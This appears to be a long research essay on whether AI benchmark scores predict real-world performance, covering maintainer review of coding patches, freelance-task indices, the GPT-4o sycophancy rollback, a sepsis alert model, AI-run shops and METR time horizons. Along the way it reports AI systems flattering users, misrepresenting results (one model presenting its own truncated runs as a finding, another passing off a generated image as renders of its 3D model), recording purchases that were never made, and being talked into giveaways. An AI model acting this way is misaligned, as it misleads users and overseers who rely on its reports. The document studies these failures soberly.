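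In WorkWorlds, nobody else reacts to the agent or changes the files, so it can't measure the effects of interaction. It does show that a fixed test can overstate how well an agent will do at work simply because somebody tidied the files beforehand. Designers can correct this by leaving the files as they were, which takes much less work than simulating colleagues.

Tidying up the files can also make a task harder. On one of the eight tasks, agents scored 13 points lower with the experts' files, although they found the evidence just as often. Hua and Lian suspect that the experts left out related records that helped make sense of the evidence.

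A heavy workload can also lower agents' completion rates. In tests for Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work*, three agent systems completed 16.7% of their tasks when they had 12 to handle at once, but 8.7% when they had 46. A benchmark that gives agents one task at a time would not measure this drop.

The three agents in WorkWorlds ranked in the same order in both conditions, with Claude Opus 5 ahead of Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.6 was 14.2 points with all the files and only 7.7 with the experts' selection, so part of its advantage in finding things didn't show up when experts had selected the files. The best agent differed between the two conditions in three of the eight tasks, though each of those comparisons rests on few results. Switching from one expert's files to the other's for the same task changed the score by 6.6 points on average, nearly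 as much as Opus 5's 7.7-point lead.

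## Expert judgment of finished work

In CoworkerBench, a language model grades the agent's work against a list of checks. Most programming benchmarks use automatic tests. Both methods can miss problems that matter to the person using the work, so some researchers have asked experts whether the finished product is good enough.

### Patches that pass the tests and patches that maintainers accept

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes become part of its code. SWE-bench Verified uses only unit tests to judge a patch, or set of changes.

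METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares these two standards on a small scale. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the projects in METR's first trial with developers. It passed the tests for the human solution 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its patches closely and judged that none was ready for the project to accept.

Four of those 15 patches had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that fixing these four would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers needed per task. So a patch that no maintainer would accept could still save a lot of time. But the estimate is rough, and METR's staff made it by comparing each patch with the finished human solution, which a developer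 wouldn't have.

For a larger study published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that AI agents wrote for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The agents ran on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they do with real ones, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR told them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any. In the main comparison, a patch that failed the automatic tests counted as rejected without a review.

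Maintainers can also reject good work, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated the average human patch as about 90% of the way to acceptable, which suggests that many of their objections were small.

METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its corrected score is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores don't need this correction because all the human patches pass the tests.

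Acceptance averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score after the correction, compared with 34.9 points without it. Even with the correction, METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

The correction works well if maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch by chance. If they accept some bad ones, the corrected scores are too high and the real gap is larger. But the maintainers may have recognized some of the human patches and judged them more leniently, which would make the gap look too large.

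### Why the maintainers said no

Some rejected patches had only code quality problems, such as being wordy or ignoring the project's conventions. Others had more serious faults, such as breaking another part of the program or failing to fix the reported problem.

The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. METR found that Claude Opus 4 got hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far more of its rejected patches passed the tests and fell short only on quality. From Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in quality. The number of accepted patches can therefore stay flat while the work gets closer to being acceptable.

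GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models, which lowered its rank. METR also estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. GPT-5 came second of the five when judged by the automatic tests, with 39 minutes, but tied for last when judged by the maintainers' decisions, with 2 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on both measures, but its length fell from 50 minutes to 8. The exact lengths are unreliable because METR had to extrapolate from the narrow range of task lengths in SWE-bench Verified. Still, a buyer who cares about readable code could easily choose the wrong model from test scores alone.

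The study provides weaker evidence about the trend. Test scores rose faster than acceptance, so the gap grew by an estimated 9.6 points a year, but that estimate depends heavily on which models and projects are included. In the table, the numbers in parentheses are standard errors. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| | Average gap, in points | Growth of the gap, in points a year |
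|---|---|---|
| All models and projects | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that led when they came out | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

Every row has a clear gap in level, but the gap seems to have grown in two projects and may have shrunk in the third. A forecaster therefore has little reason to assume that acceptance will keep falling further behind.

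METR also warns against treating the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent submitted one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, while human developers usually get to revise their work. The study therefore compared an agent's first draft with a patch that a project had already accepted. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the remaining problems. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old.

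### When the tests reject correct work

Automatic tests can also be too strict. When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates about 30% of the tasks are broken.

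An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher then decided whether it was broken. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%).

As in SWE-bench Verified, some tests rejected working solutions over details missing from the task description. Others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers considered overly lenient tests the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI agents' review put the figure at 4.1%.

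OpenAI traces many of these problems to the way people work on open-source projects. Maintainers and contributors often discuss a change before they accept it, and they may agree on a particular name or behavior that the tests then require. An agent that gets only a short description of the task has no way to learn what they agreed on. A human newcomer could ask, so in these cases the static test underestimates what the agent could do if it could ask too.

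Only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Either the tests for those tasks were too easy, or the model guessed or remembered what the description left out. A high score therefore doesn't show that the tests are fair.

Overly strict tests could also have inflated the gap METR found, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed them. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches on 27 tasks, and found only one task where a valid patch had failed the tests. Adjusting for this hardly changed the results.

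OpenAI's earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified found a much larger share of flawed tasks, but it covered only tasks that o3 often failed, which probably have unfair tests more often than the rest. METR's 31 patches were not a random sample either, so the true rate of wrongly rejected patches is uncertain.

### Would a client accept it?

The Remote Labor Index uses paid freelance projects to test agents on a much wider range of work. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, describes 240 projects from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. They took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and were worth about $600 on average.

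The agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce everything the client ordered. Human evaluators compare the result with the professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The index's main number, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

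Part of the earlier rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better working conditions for the agents rather than better models. For the test that included Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety let agents work for up to 24 hours on a computer with over 30 professional programs. It also added a second agent that criticized each result so that the first could improve it. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, and the other models had $50.

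The scoring rule may also make progress look sudden. A project counts only if the whole result is acceptable, so agents can improve for a long time without raising the automation rate, and then pass the standard on many projects at once. One client wanted a 3D model and pictures of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but it was still judged unprofessional because the prongs holding the stone were crude. A somewhat better AI model might produce an acceptable result.

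The index's results on long tasks also differ from the half-life model, in which agents fail more often as the human working time increases. The Center for AI Safety found that success on these projects did not fall as the time a professional had needed increased, and may have risen slightly. Transcribing music can be quick for a skilled person but too hard for current models, while a model can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. Human working time may predict difficulty fairly well within programming, but it predicts it poorly across such different kinds of work.

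### Can a model replace the expert judge?

Expert review is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, an agent that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept them. The center adjusted the judge's threshold to match human evaluators' overall verdict on four older models, then applied it to two newer ones.

| | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the automated judge |
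|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge overestimated the newer models' success by a factor of two to three, but its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. Its scores would be useful for choosing a model but misleading for deciding how much work to give it.

The judge probably fails because it needs many of the same skills as the agent it judges. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model but used an image generator to make an attractive picture. Anyone who opened the 3D model could see that the picture didn't come from it, but a judge that can't use the software reliably may look only at the picture.

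GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, has a smaller problem of the same kind. GDPval's automated grader agrees with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other, according to the Center for AI Safety. OpenAI does not consider the grader a full substitute for human experts.

GDPval gives the system a full brief and grades a single deliverable. A project in the Remote Labor Index can require several deliverables that must fit together, such as the floor plan, the furniture layouts and the bathroom pictures. A good GDPval result is therefore stronger evidence that a system can produce a usable piece of work that someone has already defined than that it could take over a whole commission.

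### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

A freelancer's client may care only about the final product, but an employer also expects new staff to learn how the organization works. Epoch AI tested this by giving six models 11 of its own tasks in a first round in October, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

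In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. The paper explains that this doesn't mean AI could do 65% of the work, because the models may have met mostly the easier criteria, and Epoch AI would have rejected every result or sent it back for changes.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A grader using a checklist could give credit for the working code and clear report even though the main conclusion was wrong. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

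The test leaves out at least one task that a model could do. Hong, Burnham and Bye removed basic chart-making because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. This is sensible for a test meant to track progress, but the 65% therefore describes work that is still difficult for AI. To estimate how much of the whole job a model could do, an employer would have to count chart-making too.

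The overall verdict was the same for newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in November none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two at the top of its own Epoch Capabilities Index. The index may well have identified the best of the six, but a top score did not mean that a model met the standard.

This result is compatible with Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Epoch AI's tasks often require judgment about what is worth studying or showing, and the people who set them know its standards very well. But Epoch AI is only one small organization, and a company with more routine work might be able to hand over much more of it to AI.

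### Questions, comments and second drafts

A freelancer unsure about the ring could ask the client how the prongs should look, or send a sketch before making the final model. Agents in the Remote Labor Index must work from the brief and the files alone. In the METR and Epoch AI studies, too, the expert judged the work only after the agent had finished, and the agent had no chance to respond.

This probably makes the results too low for agents that respond well to criticism. The Remote Labor Index gives some support for this, since the Center for AI Safety found that criticism from the second agent improved the results. But that agent replaces only part of what a client does, because it can detect that a picture doesn't match the brief but can't supply what the client forgot to write down.

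Working with a real client could also make results worse. The client may misunderstand a draft, ask for something that doesn't work or change the request halfway through. In the small SWE-DIVE experiment, comments from a simulated user led a programming agent to break working code more often. We therefore can't infer from an acceptance rate for first drafts how many projects would eventually succeed.

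Revision also takes the expert's time. Suppose a maintainer accepts half of an agent's patches on the first review, and half of the remaining ones after each round of comments. With up to three reviews per patch, the maintainer accepts 87.5% of the patches, but does an average of 1.75 reviews per patch instead of one. If each review takes 20 minutes, that is 35 minutes per patch, which may be more than a small fix is worth.

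METR suggests a study that would measure this burden by comparing how long agents and people take to finish a patch when both can revise their work. Such a study could also count the maintainers' hours, since an agent might finish sooner than a person but take up more of the maintainers' time.

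## Records from deployed systems and reports from the people who use them

After an AI system is released, people rate it, argue with it, work around it and sometimes exploit it. Their reactions change the inputs it receives later, and its makers use some of these reactions as data to train or evaluate it. Records from real use contain these reactions but rarely include a comparison group, and the company that holds the records usually decides what to publish.

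### A ChatGPT update that passed its tests

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, reinforced their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

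OpenAI had tested the update on fixed sets of tasks covering math, programming, conversation and personality. It had also run safety tests, mainly for harm that a malicious user could do, and experts inside the company had talked to the model. A small number of real users had tried the update in an A/B test, which compares how people rate and use two versions of a product.

Results on the fixed tasks were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts felt that something was slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the experts' doubts.

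The A/B test probably failed because it shared a weakness with the training, even though it was interactive and involved real people, which should have made it more realistic than any simulation. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them, so the reward makes such answers more common, and an A/B test that counts ratings records the change as an improvement. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably amplified the problem, although several other changes that had each looked good separately may have contributed.

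In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. A compliment that earns a thumbs-up today may annoy or harm the same person a month later, and a short test would miss that.

Flattery can also show up before release. A fixed set of prompts could measure at least some of it, and OpenAI said it would add tests for it. So part of the failure was that the existing tests didn't check for flattery. OpenAI's account also gives no figures for how much more the model flattered people, so outsiders can't judge the size of the change.

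### A sepsis alert that alters its own records

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can be fatal. Epic, a company that sells electronic health record software, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. The usual measure of such a model is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. This chance is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 from tests at three sites.

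In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on the records of 27,697 hospital patients. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic, the model's developer, disputed the study.

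In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's own analysis was not wrong and explains that the two sides defined sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three outside studies and found a combined result of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals.

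A test on one set of past records didn't predict the result on another, even though no feedback loop was involved yet. The loop starts when staff act on the alerts, because the treatment they give changes the records later used to check whether the alerts were right.

Suppose an alert correctly identifies ten patients who would have developed sepsis. Doctors treat all ten early and prevent the illness in four. The records now show six correct alerts and four false alarms, although all ten warnings were right. If Epic retrained the model on these records, the model would rate patients like those four as safe. This kind of performative prediction makes a good model look bad. A hospital can avoid the distortion by running the model without showing its alerts, or by withholding them for randomly chosen patients, but staff may reasonably refuse either if they think the alerts save lives.

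Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined it in 227,091 hospital stays across four US health systems and found scores between 0.82 and 0.92. Results still varied a lot between institutions, and most alerts were false alarms.

Those two findings are compatible because sepsis is uncommon. If 70 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, a model that flags 80% of them and 20% of the others raises 56 correct alerts and 186 false ones. Nurses who see more than three false alarms for every real one may start to ignore them all, which is another feedback loop that accuracy tests of the model can't measure. The study recommends that hospitals test the model on their own patients and silence some of the alerts.

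### Eye screening in Thai clinics

An older case shows how staff can change which patients a system screens. Google had trained a model that detected diabetic eye disease in collections of retinal photographs about as accurately as specialists. Beede and colleagues then watched nurses use it at 11 clinics in Thailand for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020).

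During the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs for poor quality. Nurses often took the pictures in rooms they couldn't darken properly, and slow internet connections slowed the queue. Patients whose photographs the system rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long trip for someone with healthy eyes. Some nurses therefore discouraged patients from taking part.

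A model that rejects unclear photographs only has to judge the clear ones, so its accuracy score could stay high while the clinic's service got worse. A fixed test that included photographs from ordinary clinics would have revealed the rejections, but it could not have shown that nurses would steer patients away.

### A shop whose customers learned to haggle

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs let a language model run a small shop with real customers. The project followed Vending-Bench, a simulated test in which an agent tries to make money from a vending machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which covers a simulated year and includes late deliveries and suppliers who try to cheat.

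For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, consisting of a small refrigerator and some baskets. Claude chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers, while people stocked the shelves. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money. Claude priced metal cubes below cost, told customers for a while to send payments to an account that didn't exist, and ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online.

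Customers also talked the agent into giving them discount codes. Others then cited those discounts to lower prices they had already been quoted. When somebody pointed out that an employee discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, the agent announced that it would end the discounts. It was offering them again within days. Each concession gave customers a reason to ask for another, so the agent's early mistakes made its later work harder.

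By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. None of the AI agents running them had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. These customers were not typical, though, since many worked in AI and people at every site tried to trick the agent, usually several times a day.

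Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that the shop did better in its second phase, when weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The shop now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic had also given it better tools, such as a display of what each item had cost. One of the most useful changes was an instruction to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Because all this changed at around the same time, we can't tell how much the better models contributed to the improvement.

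Anthropic also added a second agent as the shop's chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%, but this agent approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic suspects that the second agent shared the shopkeeper's weaknesses because both ran on the same model. Neither agent objected to a customer's plan to fix the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) notes that reporters also quickly manipulated the agent when Anthropic moved the test to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom.

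### From the vending machine to a store and a café

By June 2026, Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted that people could run the vending machine much better than AI does. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes him but reports no results from a machine managed by a person. Before the Fortune conference where he said this, about 25 of the magazine's journalists sent another of Andon's agents dozens of requests at once. The agent rejected a forged letter, but it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

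Andon has moved on to harder businesses, a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, where agents hire and manage people. Petersson said in a talk, *Vending-Bench* (2026), that both were doing poorly. The café's agent once ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove, according to an Andon post quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). The store's agent fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but somebody first had to remind it of a policy it had written itself (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). The store was still losing money in September, although its employees were content, according to *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* (Schäfer).

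The agents did improve in some respects. A visitor failed to bargain down the price of a $75 hoodie, and Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that the agent resisted better than he had expected. At the café, one agent accepted a request for a 99% discount. Its successor refused to give an influencer a free item in exchange for publicity, although the publicity might have been worth it.

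The café also gave a clear example of the data loop that affects hiring algorithms. When Andon asked the agent to justify the opening hours, it found no sales outside them and concluded that the hours were right, but the café had never been open at any other time. The agent could have tested its conclusion by opening an hour earlier for a week, which a system that only answers questions can't do.

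It is hard to compare models using a single business. Andon replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.5 at the café, and results seemed to improve, but Gemini had run the café during the unusual weeks of publicity after it opened. In the Vending-Bench results that Petersson presented, Claude Opus 4.7 did better than the newer Opus 4.8. Nobody can tell from the store or the café whether that ranking would hold with real customers.

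Andon let Gemini run a radio station, and the agent played a song closely associated with Nazi marches when a listener asked for it. Andon copied the station's records up to such a request and ran each of several models 25 times from that point. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of the runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. Replaying an incident this way lets researchers compare models, but only on that one decision.

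Starting from real records may also make models less likely to treat the test as a simulation. In a purely simulated business, Claude Fable considered refusing a refund because the customer wasn't real. How it treats simulated customers may therefore not reliably predict how it would treat real ones.

### Logs of real programming sessions

Logs of ordinary use can show how often something happens, unlike stories from individual shops. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with AI agents on more than 700 public projects. The programmers had installed a tool that records these conversations and tracks which lines of code came from the agent.

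In sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on 50.2% of prompts. They corrected its approach, rejected what it had done or reported that something was broken. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. Of the code that agents wrote, 59.4% ended up in a commit (a saved change to the project), and people deleted most of the rest.

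A session could still succeed after a user objected. A language model rated how well the agent had met the user's requests in each session, on a scale from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. So although many first attempts needed correction, the conversation usually led to something useful.

The most common specific request in the logs was to explain existing code (18.2% of prompts), which a benchmark of bug fixes doesn't cover. Users changed their goal halfway through, as in some of the paired tests, in fewer than one session in ten. The most common type of user kept the same goal and corrected the details, so tests that simulate such users are probably closer to everyday programming than tests in which the goal changes.

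Baumann and colleagues also compared sessions by who had written the code that the user kept.

| | Person wrote all of it | Both wrote some | Agent wrote over 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 25.0% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| Agent's code that reached a commit | – | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| New security flaws per 1,000 lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Median cost of AI per 100 lines | $1.33 | $0.92 | $2.71 |

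People kept more of the agent's code when the agent wrote nearly all the code, but that code had the most security flaws. They may have kept more of it because it was better suited to the task, or because they checked it less carefully. The projects and programmers also differed between the columns, so the table can't show that leaving the work to an agent caused the extra flaws.

Some of the worst sessions are missing from the records because the tool never publishes the log if a user gives up and throws everything away. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if such sessions made up 20% of the total and were rated zero, the average rating would be 58.6 instead of 73.2. The programmers were also early users of a new tool, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes it.

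These gaps make the trend hard to interpret. In the first release of the data, in April 2026, 44.3% of agents' code reached a commit, compared with 59.4% in September. Agents probably improved in those months, but the number of projects also more than tripled and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%, so part of the increase may come from different users and tools.

### A gain that depended on who got the help

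*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of AI in an ordinary workplace, compared customer-support workers who had an AI assistant with workers who were still waiting for it. The study covered more than 5,000 workers at a software company, which made the comparison possible by introducing the assistant in stages.

The assistant read each chat with a customer and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled workers improved the most in both speed and quality. The most experienced workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

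No benchmark had measured this success. A model's score on fixed questions is the same whoever uses the model later, so it couldn't have shown that the gain would depend on the worker's experience. The result also came from an early language model that would score poorly on current tests. The product's design probably helped, because the assistant received the whole conversation as input, whereas participants in the Oxford medical trial had to work out what to tell the model.

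Here the feedback loops mostly helped. Customers treated the workers better and asked for a manager less often, which makes the next reply easier to write. Workers also seemed to learn from the suggestions, since they kept some of their gains when the assistant was down. But the assistant had learned from the conversations of the company's best workers, so if everyone starts to follow its suggestions, later versions could have fewer new solutions to learn from.

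METR found a slowdown among experienced programmers who knew their projects very well, which fits the same pattern. But support workers answer many similar questions, and the company had plenty of good answers to train the AI on, so their 15% gain is weak evidence about jobs in which each problem is new.

### How people use benchmark scores

In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in research, policy and product development about how they use benchmarks. Most were comfortable using scores to compare models, and a low score could rule a model out, but a high score did not guarantee that anyone would use it.

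Academics generally considered public benchmarks good enough to track progress in research. People who made products or policy often found them inadequate because the tasks were too far from what they needed. Many of them built their own tests, which often fell short too, or evaluated models in some other way.

This is a sensible way to use evidence that ranks models better than it predicts how well they will work. Ruling a model out is less safe when a test has unfair tasks, or when interaction would let a weak model ask for what it needs. The interviews covered only 19 people, all in the US and some recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so they show how some practitioners think but not how common each view is. The interviews also date from September 2024, before most companies had tried agents on long tasks.

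Even a good test of one task can mislead a buyer about the whole job, because speeding up one stage may only move the bottleneck to a later one. Suppose a research team thinks of four good ideas a month and can test all four. If AI doubles the number of ideas but not the number of experiments, the team will publish no more results than before, unless AI also helps it choose better ideas to test. A benchmark of hypothesis writing would measure the increase in ideas but not whether the team published more results.

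### Which cases become public

OpenAI, Anthropic and Andon Labs published detailed accounts of their own failures. But outsiders still depend on what these companies chose to describe, and a company that corrects a bad update may never mention it. Hospitals and universities can check a product independently, as they did with the sepsis model, but only if they have the records.

In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar argue that AI systems with impressive benchmark results very often work unreliably in practice. Their main examples are a faulty map of the United States made by GPT-5 and Devin, a programming agent that disappointed people who tried it. These examples show that a high score can coincide with poor results, but not how often it does, because news coverage favors failures. Chowdhury and Kumar also have a stake in the argument, since they run organizations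 that offer more realistic evaluations.

People are less likely to report uneventful successes, such as a support chat that went well, than failures. Petersson told Fortune that after six months the vending machine "was doing so well that it started to become a bit boring". Andon responded by giving its agents a harder business, where they began to fail in new ways, so public coverage shifted to those failures while the vending machine kept working. Estimating how often deployed systems succeed would require something like the customer-support study for many more products, with a gradual release and results from every user, including those who gave up.

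## Statistics across models: do higher scores go with better real results?

To find out whether models with higher benchmark scores generally do better work, researchers have to put many models on a common scale, because records from a single shop or hospital can't show such a pattern. METR's scale expresses a model's ability in human working time, while the Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks.

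### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to read the time horizon as how long an agent can work unattended.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals did most of the tasks, and METR averaged the times of their successful attempts. It used researchers' estimates of the times for 21 tasks. Each agent tried each task about eight times, and a program scored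 the results.

For each agent, METR fits the curve

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the agent's horizon. The number β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The length at which agents succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than h. With a factor of five, an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. (Ord's half-life model fits a different curve to the same kind of data.)

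A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

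Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of leading models grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. It doubled about every 207 days, with a confidence interval from 166 to 240. Kwa and colleagues trust this rate more than any single model's horizon, because if their tasks were unusually hard, every model's horizon would be too short by a similar factor and the rate would hardly change.

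### Messier tasks, lower success, similar progress

METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which real work often lacks. To see whether this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task is novel, whether resources are limited and whether the environment changes. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But their success improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks, and showed no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

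This is some of the best evidence that the trend in scores transfers even when the level of the scores doesn't. But it covers a narrow range of messiness, because a program could score even the messiest tasks. Kwa and colleagues say that realistic work often involves other agents, changing conditions and a need for high reliability, and that these differences cast doubt on whether such rapid progress will generalize.

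The level of the time horizon also depends on whose working time METR uses. In a small experiment with fixes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents did about as well as predicted from the contractors' times, but worse than predicted from the maintainers' times. A two-hour horizon based on the times of people new to the code could therefore correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's work. This may help explain why AI didn't save time for the experienced developers in METR's first trial.

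METR's follow-up study, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), found that horizons also grew exponentially in other kinds of work, but at very different levels. Horizons for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

### A horizon of about a week

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's enlarged task set, estimates that time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from The Information, reports that by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

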